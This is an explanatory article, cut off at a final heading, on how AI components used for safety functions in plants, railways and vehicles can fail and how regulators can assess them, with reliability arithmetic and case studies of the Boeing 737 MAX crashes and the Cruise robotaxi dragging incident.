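# AI as a safety component in transport, energy and industrial plant: how it fails and how regulators can assess it

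## What does a safety component do, and what changes when it is an AI system?

A safety component is a part of a machine, vehicle or industrial plant that performs a safety function, or whose failure would endanger people or property. A safety function is a task meant to prevent a hazard (a potential source of harm) from causing harm, or to limit that harm. Railway signals, crane load indicators and the emergency shutdown systems of chemical works all perform safety functions. Engineers have long built safety components from relays, valves and ordinary software. Some operators now use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of this work, mostly models trained on examples to recognise people, obstacles or failing machines. The EU's AI Act defines the term in its own words, but the engineering idea is older and belongs to a discipline called functional safety.

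The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2004) defines functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on equipment operating correctly in response to its inputs. A sensor that cuts the power before an electric motor overheats is an example of functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation protects against the same hazard but does not count as functional safety, because it does not respond to an input.

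A pressure vessel shows how the parts fit together. Suppose a reaction builds up pressure inside a steel vessel that may burst above 100 bar. A controller adjusts the inlet valve to hold the pressure near 80 bar. At 88 bar an alarm sounds, and an operator has a few minutes to act. At 93 bar an automatic shutdown closes a second inlet valve. At 98 bar the pressure itself opens a spring-loaded relief valve, which vents the contents. These figures are invented, but the arrangement is ordinary. *Functional safety* (2008), the Bureau of Indian Standards' reprint of the 2003 international guidelines for process plants, uses nearly the same case. Its safety function is to keep a named vessel below 100 bar, and one way to do this is to close a named valve within five seconds of a pressure reading.

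The same vessel illustrates the other terms. A demand is an occasion when the hazard is present and the safety function has to act, such as when the controller sticks and the pressure climbs. A missed demand occurs if the shutdown valve stays open, or takes a minute to close when the vessel has only seconds. A false activation, which plant engineers also call a nuisance or spurious trip, occurs if a faulty sensor shuts the plant at a harmless 80 bar. A safe state is a condition in which the hazard is under control, as it is when the inlet is closed and the pressure is falling. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-1* (2003) notes that a safe state sometimes lasts only while control continues. An aircraft in flight, for example, is safe only while it is being controlled.

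The automatic shutdown, the relief valve and the operator who responds to the alarm are each a layer of protection, a safeguard meant to stop an accident if the others fail. If rust seizes the shutdown valve open, the plant keeps running as usual, because normal operation doesn't require the valve to move. This is a latent failure, a fault that stays hidden until the component is needed or tested.

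### Control and protection

The controller in this example works all the time to keep the pressure where production needs it. The alarm, the shutdown and the relief valve act only when control has failed. *Control systems*, guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, makes the same distinction between control, which keeps the plant within normal operating limits, and protection, which guards against excursions beyond safe limits. It divides automatic protection into trips, which detect an excursion and bring the plant to a safe state, and interlocks, which block an action that would start one. An interlock releases by itself once the condition clears, but a trip normally should not, so that a person has to look at the plant before it restarts.

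The Bureau of Indian Standards guidelines explain why engineers have kept control and protection separate. The most important reason is to avoid sharing equipment. If the controller and the shutdown system use the same valve and it jams open, the pressure rises and the shutdown system cannot close the valve to stop it. Separation also lets the plant's engineers adjust the controller without revisiting the safety system each time, and lets assessors validate a small protective system instead of the whole system. Finally, if the two were combined, the rules for changing safety software would also have to cover the programming of everyday control.

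The 2003 standard permits control and safety functions to share devices if an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. Some vendors now sell controllers that run control and safety code on one processor. The 61508 Association (2023), an industry body for functional safety, accepts that software can keep the two logically separate in such a controller, but warns that demonstrating their independence is harder. In an instruction to its inspectors, HSE asks for independence "wherever reasonably practicable", even where the safety function needs only low reliability.

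That instruction also covers cases where nobody has yet assessed the risk. In that case, an instrument performs a safety function if, in the inspector's opinion, its action relates to preventing an event that could reasonably be expected to cause serious injury, ill health or environmental damage. The supplier's name for the product does not matter, so a camera system sold as an "efficiency tool" falls under the instruction if one of its functions is to stop a vehicle before it hits someone.

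### Probability of failure on demand and the SIL bands

Some safety functions rarely have to act, which by convention means no more than about once a year. Engineers usually measure their reliability by the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the function fails when it is needed. They rate functions that act more often, or all the time, by dangerous failures per hour, and the two scales do not convert into each other. The standards group PFD into four safety integrity levels (SILs), each ten times stricter than the one below.

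| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Missed demands |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

SIL 4 is rare in process plants. Under the 2003 standard, designers should avoid it where they reasonably can, because few organisations can sustain that performance over the life of a plant. Human operators are at the other end of the scale. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action on one demand in ten, and allows one in a hundred only after exceptional care with alarms, instructions and training.

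These numbers give an estimate of how often the vessel would burst. HSE does not accept a claim that an ordinary controller fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, which is about once in eleven years, or 0.088 times a year. If the controller fails at that rate, the operator misses one demand in ten, the shutdown misses one in 200 and the relief valve misses one in 100, the estimate is 0.088 × 0.1 × 0.005 × 0.01, or about one burst in 2.3 million years. If the shutdown valve has seized, its factor rises from 0.005 to 1 and the estimate becomes one burst in about 11,000 years, a two-hundredfold increase in risk with no visible change in the control room. The calculation also assumes that the layers fail independently. A common cause failure, in which one cause disables two or more safeguards, breaks that assumption.

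Much of a PFD comes from faults that go undiscovered between tests. If a valve develops a hidden dangerous fault once in a hundred years on average, and technicians test it every year, each fault stays hidden for half a year on average. The valve is therefore unable to work about 0.5 per cent of the time, which gives it a PFD of 0.005, in the SIL 2 band. If the technicians test it only every three years, the PFD triples to 0.015 and the valve drops to SIL 1.

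A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to the whole chain from sensor to valve. The US Los Alamos National Laboratory's engineering standard *Instrumented Systems Used in Safety Significant and Hazardous Processes Design Guidance* (2014) adds the probability of failure on demand (PFD) of a sensor and its logic, 0.002, to that of a valve, 0.005, to get a PFD of 0.007 for the function. An AI model usually replaces one link in the chain, most often the logic that turns a sensor signal into a decision. A supplier's accuracy figure for the model is therefore little guide to the function's SIL until someone has included the failure probabilities of the other parts, such as the camera, wiring and brake.

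A SIL sets requirements for how a system is developed as well as a numerical target. The standards separate random hardware failures, such as a worn transmitter, from systematic failures, which have a definite cause, such as a mistake in the specification or the software. They treat only random failures as statistically predictable. To guard against systematic failures, they prescribe methods of specification, design, review and testing that become more rigorous with each level. This distinction matters for AI because its typical errors are systematic.

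### Four roles for AI

An AI system can perform the safety function itself, supervise another safety system, advise a person who then acts, or run the process with a non-AI safeguard as backup. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on AI in functional safety, classifies uses of AI in a broadly similar way.

A camera over the entrance to a robot cell can perform the safety function. A model classifies each image, and when it detects a person past a painted line, the system cuts power to the robot. If the model misses the person, no other part of the function will stop the robot. A forward-facing camera that brakes a train for an obstacle works the same way. HSE's *Health and safety updates* (2026) lists work on AI standards for people-detection systems among the case studies in its annual science review.

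AI's role in safety is less visible when it supervises other equipment. A model might compare how fast a shutdown valve closes at each test with its earlier tests and flag a valve that is beginning to stick. If the model misses the fault, the error injures nobody that day, but the fault stays hidden. How much safety depends on the model is determined by what the plant's managers do with its results. Very little does if they treat its warnings as an addition to the usual tests. If they extend the test interval from one year to three because the model reports a healthy valve, the arithmetic above shows how much safety then depends on it.

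In the advisory role, a person decides whether to act on the AI's output. *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) collected 247 industrial uses of AI for HSE. One is a system that scans closed-circuit television for missing protective equipment and traffic violations and flags them to supervisors. The respondent who described it saw few new risks apart from overconfidence that the AI could replace supervision. Much of the collection came from an anonymous survey circulated mainly on LinkedIn, so it shows which uses exist but not how common they are. In energy, joint guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the cyber security agencies of the United States and Australia, mentions models that predict a power grid's frequency dynamics for operators.

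Advice from an AI system can be a safety risk even when a human makes the decision. Where a safety function needs an operator to act, HSE's guidance counts both the operator and the alarm that prompts the action as part of the safety system, so their error rates combine. If a model misses one gas leak in 20, and the operator mishandles one in ten of the warnings that do arrive, together they fail on about 14.5 per cent of leaks. That failure rate is too high for even SIL 1.

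The best-documented example of AI running a process is at the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials, a Japanese synthetic rubber maker. Operators there used to adjust two valves on a distillation column about every 15 minutes to balance the liquid level against the recovery of waste heat. ENEOS and the automation company Yokogawa trained a controller on a simulator of the column using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. For the next six months the controller only recommended settings, and operators typed in those they accepted. In early 2022 it ran the column directly for 35 days, and Yokogawa (2023) reports that the column used about 40 per cent less steam than under manual control.

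This is a case of the fourth role because ENEOS left its other safeguards in place. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026) reports that rule-based limits constrain the model's actions, the existing alarms and interlocks remain active, and operators can switch back to conventional control. Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The article reports more than four years of operation without model-related problems. However, Yokogawa sponsored the article, and neither account gives the figure a safety engineer would ask for first, which is how often the alarms and interlocks had to act before and after the change. An AI controller performs no safety function in this arrangement, but it sets the demand rate on the systems that do. If it doubles the number of excursions, it doubles the expected number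 of accidents, even though every safeguard performs as it did before.

These roles depend on how a system is used. The television system in the HSE collection currently advises. If an engineer wired its output to a conveyor's stop circuit, the same model would perform a safety function, and the evidence that justified showing its output on a supervisor's screen might not justify letting it control the conveyor.

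### What is new in a learned component

IEC's guide works through the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When someone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the system must cut power to the motor and apply the brake so that the blade stops within one second. A tester can check all of this with a ruler and a stopwatch. The function must also meet SIL 2.

A camera that must stop a machine when a person approaches has to recognise someone crouching, someone carrying a sheet of plywood, and someone in a grey overall against a grey wall. An engineer cannot define a person by a measurement in millimetres or list every pattern of pixels that could show one. The developer instead collects labelled images, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. The developer can still specify the task, the response time and the tolerable rate of misses,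 but there is no written rule connecting input to output that a reviewer could use to check the design line by line.

Behaviour then depends on what the training examples contained. ISO/IEC's report warns that a model will be wrong if its training data leave out important cases, and that adding more common cases can make it worse by steering it away from rare but real ones. This is a problem for a safety function because demands on it are rare. A plant that has run well for twenty years has many recordings of normal pressure and perhaps none of a runaway reaction.

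The errors of a learned component also cluster in particular conditions, whereas a worn relay fails at an unpredictable moment, whatever the weather. A vision model that misses a pedestrian against a low sun will tend to miss the next one in the same light, and checking again a tenth of a second later mostly repeats the miss. Suppose a hypothetical obstacle detector at a level crossing misses 0.1 per cent of obstacles in ordinary light and half of them in low sun. If low sun makes up 0.5 per cent of the test cases, the overall miss rate is 0.35 per cent, which would fall in the SIL 2 band. At a west-facing crossing where 30 per cent of the demands come in low sun, the same detector misses 15 per cent of obstacles, too many even for SIL 1. The model is the same, but its operating conditions, meaning the mix of situations it meets in use and their frequencies, are different. A PFD for a learned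 component therefore means little without a statement of the operating conditions it is based on.

Ordinary software also has systematic faults and repeats them just as consistently. But a programmer who finds one can usually correct the faulty line and argue that the rest of the program behaves as before. The usual repair for a learned model is retraining on more data, which can alter its behaviour anywhere, including in situations it used to handle correctly. ISO/IEC's report makes this point about continuous improvement, where each update moves the function further from the behaviour that the testers verified. A retrained model therefore can't be treated as the same component for safety purposes, as a new relay of the same type can.

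A model that is left unchanged can become less accurate as sensors age and plants change, because conditions depart from the training data. This is called drift, and its severity varies. Yokogawa reports that the model at Yokkaichi stayed in use, unaltered, after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. That is encouraging, though the model works on a single column with a handful of measured variables, a much narrower range of conditions than a train encounters.

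AI systems do not all share these properties to the same degree. Where a known physical relationship links the inputs to the output, ISO/IEC's report accepts that a model can be transparent and complete enough to meet existing safety requirements. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are at the other extreme, and the CISA and ACSC guidance concludes that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control.

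### Direct harm and failed protection

Public discussion of dangerous machines mostly concerns direct harm, in which an error starts the movement that does the damage. For example, an AI system plans a bad path for a robot arm, and the arm strikes a worker.

Harm can also occur when an AI system fails to provide protection. In this case, the robot arm runs a conventional program and moves as its programmer intended. A worker steps into its path to pick up a dropped part. A scanner with an AI model should trigger a protective stop, but the model does not detect the worker and the arm completes its movement. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) lists the protective stop, along with the emergency stop, as a standard example of a safety function. The injury may be the same as when an AI system controls the arm, but here the AI system failed to stop a movement it did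 not cause. Its error caused harm only because the worker needed protection at that moment, and the same error on an empty floor would have had no visible effect.

The distinction also affects what people can learn from experience. Someone can see and log a badly planned movement even if it hits only a crate, but a flaw that would make a detector miss a worker produces no event to log until a worker is there.

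A protective system can also cause harm directly through false activation. Emergency braking is meant to make a car safe by stopping it, but if the system reacts to a shadow on a motorway, the car behind may run into the braking car.

In some designs, a single error can cause both kinds of harm. For example, a robot arm might use one vision model both to plan its path around people and to trigger the protective stop. If the model mistakes a crouching worker for a pallet, the planner sends the arm through the space where the worker is, and the protective stop does not trigger because the model has not detected a person. The 2003 process standard describes the same problem with valves and sensors. It cautions that when control and protection share a part, the failure of that part immediately creates a demand that the safety system may be unable to meet.

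## How can a system that only watches for danger cause an accident?

An accident requires both a demand and a safety function that fails to meet it, so engineers estimate the accident rate by multiplying the two:

accident rate = demand rate × PFD

Suppose something blocks a level crossing in front of a train twice a year, and the obstacle detector misses one obstacle in 100. Multiplying the two gives an expected 0.02 collisions a year, or one in 50 years. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* gives this formula for functions that rarely have to act. When demands come constantly, there is no time to find a fault before the function is needed, and the accident rate can rise as high as the rate of dangerous failures. According to IEC text reproduced in Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, the formula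 holds only if the protective system is adequately independent of the equipment whose failures create the demands.

### How long a hardware fault stays hidden

For hardware, the PFD depends mainly on how long a fault can go unnoticed. On average a hidden fault lasts half the test interval, as with the shutdown valve that technicians tested once a year, so the general formula is:

average PFD ≈ rate of undetected dangerous faults × test interval ÷ 2

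A gas detector that develops a dangerous hidden fault once per million hours on average, and is tested every year (8,760 hours), has an average probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.000001 × 8,760 ÷ 2, or about 0.0044. That is about 38 hours a year out of order. The chance that the detector has failed is zero just after a successful test and rises almost linearly to twice the average by the next one. A detector can therefore meet its PFD target on average but miss it for part of every year.

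The formula implies that testing more often lowers the PFD, but this works only for faults the test can find. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* illustrates this with invented figures for a shutdown valve that has 0.016 dangerous faults a year. If technicians can test the valve fully only when the plant shuts down every four years, its PFD is 0.032. Adding a partial test every three months, in which the valve moves a little without closing, finds more than half of the faults and lowers the PFD to 0.015. Even an hourly partial test would not lower it below 0.014, because the remaining faults would still go undetected until the full test.

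Some faults escape every routine test. *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues, 2010), a handbook from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, describes a gas detector that technicians check by feeding test gas through a special port. The detector passes even if dirt has blocked the main openings, where gas from a real leak would have to enter. A valve may also close in every test and then fail to close against full process pressure. The handbook calls these test independent failures and adds to the PFD a separate probability for them that does not depend on the test interval.

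### Why a learned error is different

Most of an AI model's errors belong in that separate term because they are systematic. A model that cannot recognise a person kneeling behind a trolley has had that fault since it was installed, however many routine tests it has passed.

*Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* explains the mathematics of this for software in general. A software error usually appears only when a demand runs the program. Until then the program is available, so it adds nothing to an average PFD calculated from downtime. It has its own probability of failure per demand, which more frequent testing does not change. A supplier who derives a PFD from component fault rates and test intervals has therefore accounted for the camera and processor but not the model.

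If a technician in a high-visibility vest walks up to a machine at noon each month and the camera system stops it, the test confirms that the camera has power, the wiring is intact and the software is running. But it gives little evidence that the system would detect someone in dark overalls at dusk. Testing daily instead of monthly would reduce the hardware's contribution to the probability of failure on demand (PFD) by a factor of about 30, but would not change the model's contribution.

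Dario, Chenevier and colleagues note in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) that a model can fail even on inputs that resemble its training data, and that neural networks are often overconfident when they are wrong. An operator therefore can't assume that a confident output is correct.

The usual calculation for software also treats each demand as an independent trial with the same chance of failure. The level-crossing detector does not fit that assumption, because its chance of failure was higher in low sun, when it missed half of all obstacles. Fog can also raise it.

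### The same detector in clear weather and in fog

A detector that watches the track ahead of a train might miss 0.5 per cent of obstacles in clear weather and 20 per cent in fog. Its overall PFD is the average of the two miss rates, weighted by the share of demands that occur in each kind of weather. With one demand a year, the results are as follows.

| Mix of demands | Contribution of clear weather | Contribution of fog | PFD | Expected time between accidents |
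|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set, 5% in fog | 0.95 × 0.005 = 0.00475 | 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01 | 0.015 (SIL 1) | 68 years |
| Actual service, 50% in fog | 0.50 × 0.005 = 0.0025 | 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10 | 0.10 (just short of SIL 1) | 10 years |

Half the detector's demands can come in fog even on a line that is foggy for only 5 per cent of the time, because the detector faces a demand only when the driver has not already stopped the train. Suppose obstacles appear equally often in all weathers, and the driver fails to stop for 2 per cent of them in clear weather and 38 per cent in fog. Then exactly half the demands come in fog. A test set that matched the weather on the line perfectly would still underestimate the PFD nearly sevenfold, because only 5 per cent of its cases would be in fog, compared with half of the real demands.

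Under this weighting, halving the miss rate in fog reduces the PFD in service from 0.1025 to 0.0525, while halving the miss rate in clear weather reduces it only to 0.1013. An overall accuracy score on the original test set would make the two improvements look much closer in value than they are.

In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) measured a gap of this kind in a widely used type of object detector. They trained it on road images and sorted its results by weather and time of day. It found 65 per cent of the people in all the validation images and the same share in clear daylight, but 58 per cent on rainy nights and 23 per cent (5 out of 22) in fog at dawn or dusk.

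With only 22 people in fog, the true figure for fog could plausibly lie between about 8 and 45 per cent, though even 45 per cent is well below the overall result. These figures are not PFDs, because the researchers counted every labelled person in single images, whereas a braking system gets many images of the same person and needs to react only to people in danger. But an average PFD can hide poor performance in fog in the same way as the overall figure did here. That figure was very precise because the set contained more than 24,000 people, and the 22 in fog had almost no influence on it.

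### Late detection

A safety function also misses a demand if it acts too late. A train travelling at 72 km/h (20 metres per second) needs 200 metres to stop if it brakes at 1 metre per second squared. If the detector reports an obstacle 230 metres away, the train stops with 30 metres to spare. If the report comes two seconds later, the train covers 40 of those metres before braking and hits the obstacle at about 16 km/h.

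A test that scores images one at a time can miss this, because the detector finds the obstacle in most of them. To suppress false alarms, developers often require several detections in a row before the system acts, and this wait uses up part of the same 30 metres. CISA and ASD's ACSC mention two other causes of delay in industrial plant: models too slow for the control system's timing requirements, and the time data takes to travel when part of the system runs in the cloud.

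### A lost sensor

Conventional safety logic usually detects a dead sensor. Hauge and colleagues list signal loss and out-of-range readings among the faults that automatic self-tests typically find, and a designer can make either trigger a shutdown.

A learned model may hide a sensor failure. Suppose a model estimates the state of a chemical reactor from 40 readings, and one temperature sensor fails. Many models cannot run with a missing input, so the software that prepares the data may fill the gap with the last good reading or an average. The model then classifies the reactor as normal based on the other 39 readings. This is likely to be correct during ordinary operation, because temperature, pressure and flow tend to move together. In a runaway reaction they may not, and the failed sensor may have been the only one near the hot spot. Unless the designer has made the substitution trigger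 an alarm, the control room has no sign that part of the protection is gone.

Whether a failure is dangerous also depends on how the output is wired. Hauge and colleagues point out that a loss of hydraulic pressure is dangerous if a valve needs the pressure to move to its safe position, and safe if the loss itself moves the valve there. Similarly, if a camera system sends a stop signal only when its model detects a person, the machine keeps running after the computer crashes. If the machine runs only while it receives an "all clear", the crash stops it. This second design does not protect against a model that keeps sending "all clear" based on filled-in data.

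### Drift

Drift can start when familiar objects begin to look different, for example because dust has settled on a lens or a technician has fitted a new camera. It can also start when new objects appear, such as a type of vehicle that was not on the site when the developer collected the images. In a process plant, a change of raw material or operating temperature can cause drift in a model that reads instruments.

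Experience in service is a poor guide to drift when demands are rare. Suppose a detector faces one demand a year, and its chance of missing that demand is 1 per cent in the first year, 2 per cent in the second and so on. By the tenth year its PFD is 0.10, ten times the original value. Yet it has a 63 per cent chance of missing nothing in the first nine years, and its operator could reasonably take nine years without a miss for a good safety record.

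Repeating the acceptance test every year does not show whether the model still works at the site, because an unchanged model will get the same score on the same recordings however much the site has changed. The operator needs new recordings from the site and someone to label them. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to set performance thresholds below which the plant goes back to a non-AI system. These thresholds work only if someone keeps measuring performance on current data.

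Drift towards false alarms is much easier to spot, because each false alarm interrupts work. An operator who responds by making the detector less sensitive may then cause more misses, which nobody sees.

### False activation and the choice of threshold

Most detection models produce a score, such as a number between 0 and 1, and the system acts when the score exceeds a threshold. For a given model and sensor, lowering the threshold reduces missed hazards but increases false activations, and raising it does the opposite. Fog tends to lower the scores of real obstacles, so a threshold that works well on clear images can be too high in fog.

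A detector makes so many decisions that even a very low error rate can produce many false activations. A detector that checks the track every second for 5,000 hours a year makes 18 million checks. If one check in a million gives a false alarm, the train makes 18 false stops a year. If there is also one real demand a year, about 95 per cent of stops are false, and this affects how staff respond to the next stop.

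False stops also carry risks of their own. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a railway signalling system that trips for no reason. Staff then have to direct trains manually until they have a full overview, and in that period they are more likely to let two trains into the same section of track. In process plants, a false trip leads to a restart, which has its own hazards. The accident rate therefore needs a second term:

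accident rate = demand rate × PFD + false activation rate × chance that a false activation causes an accident

The table below applies this to an invented detector with one demand a year, assuming that one false stop in 1,000 leads to an accident.

| Threshold | Share of demands missed | False stops a year | Accidents a year from misses | Accidents a year from false stops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
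| 0.8 | 10% | 1 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 10 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 200 | 0.005 | 0.200 | 0.205 |

The setting with the fewest misses can cause the most accidents. At a site with 20 demands a year, however, the totals become 2.0, 0.41 and 0.30, and the lowest threshold is the safest. A supplier who ships every unit with the same threshold is assuming a demand rate, even if the assumption is undocumented.

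This calculation assumes that stopping is the right response to a real hazard, which is not always true. If a train catches fire in a tunnel, it is usually safer to drive it out than to stop inside. Disconnecting a power station protects its turbines but can leave the rest of the grid short of power. When the safe state depends on the situation, the system has to recognise the situation before it acts, and if it gets this wrong, its protective action can cause harm.

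### The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after false activations of conventional flight-control software. The Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moved the nose down when a sensor indicated a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board.

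The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport accident investigator, describes the sequence. The readings from the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors already differed by about 21 degrees during the take-off run. Just after lift-off, a stall warning began to shake the captain's control column, although the other instruments showed that the aircraft was fairly level and flying relatively fast. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it each time with the electric trim and held the altitude. He then handed control to the first officer without explaining what he had been doing, and the first officer did not trim enough. Neither the flight manuals nor the crew's training had mentioned MCAS.

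Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) quotes the official report, which lists as a contributing factor that MCAS "was designed to rely on a single" angle-of-attack sensor. The second sensor could have exposed the fault. Boeing's certified design included a message to warn pilots when the two disagreed, but the installed software showed it only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not chosen. Neither Boeing nor the US aviation regulator noticed this before the aircraft entered service. When Boeing found out, it decided the missing message was not a safety issue and scheduled the correction for the next software update. The same problem had occurred on the flight before the accident, and KNKT concluded that the missing message contributed to an engineer's failure to fix the sensor fault after that flight.

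Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The Ethiopian investigators' final report, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, gives the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from the MCAS software "due to erroneous AOA input". The US accident investigator, the NTSB, agrees that wrong sensor values triggered MCAS but disagrees on two points that matter for allocating blame. It says an object, most likely a bird, caused the wrong values by breaking off the sensor's vane, and according to FlightGlobal, it also disputes that the crew could not have recovered the aircraft.

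MCAS contained no learned model, so the crashes are not evidence of how often AI makes mistakes, but they are relevant to the systems in which engineers might put an AI component. A perfectly accurate model that received only the faulty reading could not have detected the error, and testing with good sensor data, however extensive, would not have revealed this weakness. A PFD would not have captured the risk either. The high angle of attack existed only in the sensor data, so there was no demand for the system to miss, and the deaths count entirely under the second term of the formula.

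### The Cruise robotaxi

On 2 October 2023 a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to carry out a technical investigation and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two reports into a single timeline.

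The pedestrian was crossing against the signal. While she was in the taxi's lane, the taxi accelerated from about 9 to 22 km/h, because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the lane when it arrived. She walked into the next lane and stopped in front of a car. The taxi's predicted paths for her and that car were consistent with a collision, but its software did not check for collisions between other road users. The car hit her and threw her into the taxi's path.

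The pedestrian entered the lane about 6.5 metres ahead of the taxi, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Exponent found that immediate braking would have avoided contact. But the taxi had stopped tracking her consistently as a pedestrian, and it sent the command to brake about half a second later, in response to an unidentified object. This late detection left little time to reduce the speed of impact, and the taxi hit her at 30 km/h.

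The taxi stopped with her underneath. Its collision software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The programmed response to a side impact was to pull over and reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop meant to reduce the risk of another crash. So the taxi drove off again and dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h, while one of its cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout. It stopped only because a wheel was slipping, which the software treated as a vehicle fault. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 30 metres.

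Exponent found no hardware or software failure. Every part worked as built, so a calculation based on component faults would have missed the accident. The case is strongest as evidence about AI prediction and tracking, because the system lost track of a person who had just been hit a few metres away. The decision to pull over after a side impact was a design choice, and it would have been just as harmful in conventional code that had made the same diagnosis. A single crash also cannot show how often such errors happen, or whether human drivers would cause fewer injuries overall.

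Cruise acknowledges that California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October partly because, the department said, Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Koopman argues that the taxi should at least have needed a remote operator's approval before it moved again. It set off about a twentieth of a second after stopping and was already pulling over when the operators connected.

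## Can the AI fail together with the safeguards around it?

Layers of protection make a plant safer because their failure probabilities multiply. If an alarm and a shutdown system each miss one demand in 100, both should miss the same demand only once in 10,000. This holds only if they fail independently, meaning that the failure of one doesn't make the failure of the other more likely. Common cause failures violate this assumption, so both systems fail together more often than the calculation predicts.

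A simplified correction, which engineers call the beta-factor model, assumes that a fixed share of each safeguard's failures comes from a cause that disables the other as well. If that share is 10 per cent:

chance that both fail ≈ 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.0011

The pair now misses about one demand in 930, roughly eleven times as many as it would if the two failed independently. Almost all of these misses come from the shared cause. The table below gives the result for other shares, and for three safeguards when the shared cause disables all three.

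| Share of failures with a common cause | Two safeguards miss | Three safeguards miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 930 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |

At 10 per cent, a third safeguard of the same kind hardly helps, and an engineer gains far more by removing the shared cause.

Safeguards that share no parts can still fail from a common cause. Suppose two separately built obstacle detectors each have the miss rates used earlier, 0.5 per cent in clear weather and 20 per cent in fog, and 5 per cent of demands come in fog. Each has a PFD of about 0.015, so if they failed independently, both would miss about 0.0002 of demands. But fog degrades both at once. Even if their misses are unrelated within each kind of weather, both miss on 0.95 × 0.005² + 0.05 × 0.20², or about 0.002 of demands, roughly nine times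 as many. In general, the chance that two such detectors both miss is the square of their average miss rate plus the variance of that rate across conditions, so adding a second, similar detector helps less when performance depends more on conditions.

### Shared causes that AI can introduce

An AI model often needs many signals, and it is cheapest to take them from where the plant already collects them. If the model reads the same pressure transmitter as the automatic shutdown, a transmitter stuck at 80 bar disables both. If that transmitter is wrong on one demand in 500, adding more models that depend on it cannot bring the combined probability of failure on demand (PFD) below 0.002.

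Control and protection can also depend on the same model, as in the robot arm that used one vision model for both path planning and its protective stop. Separate teams can create this dependence by accident if they start from the same pretrained model.

The same model may also run at many sites. CISA's joint guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), advises owners to make suppliers disclose how they have built AI into a product and where its models come from. Without that information, an owner cannot tell whether two brands of device contain the same model.

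This matters most where the sites depend on each other, as on a power grid. Suppose 40 battery stations each use a model to decide whether to disconnect during a disturbance, and each model wrongly disconnects its station in one in 1,000 disturbances. If the models err independently, the grid loses three or more stations in about one in 100,000 disturbances. If all 40 stations run the same model and receive the same signal, the grid loses all 40 at once in one in 1,000 disturbances. The average number of wrong disconnections is the same in both cases, so a supplier's reliability figure for a single station would not show the difference.

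A software update can put the same new fault into a whole fleet overnight. Suppose a railway has 500 trains with one demand each a year, and an update raises the detector's miss rate from 0.5 to 5 per cent. The expected number of missed demands rises from 2.5 to 25 a year. A month's trial on five trains would probably not reveal the problem, because those trains would face only about 0.4 demands between them, with about a 2 per cent chance of a miss. Such a trial is much better at finding an increase in false stops. Fleet updates can also improve safety, since a developer who learns from one miss can correct the fault on every train.

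Network connections create another shared cause of failure. CISA warns that AI can open new paths for remote attack, and that attackers can manipulate models and their data to bypass functional safety measures. Some industrial devices with built-in AI need an internet connection to work. Unlike a random fault, an attacker who reached both the controller and the shutdown system could choose when to create a demand and disable the protection against it at the same time. Multiplying the two systems' PFDs would not measure that risk. CISA's guidance recommends sending data out of the plant's network to the AI without giving the AI lasting access back in. This suits a model that advises staff, but not one that has to close a valve.

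### When AI supervises another safety system

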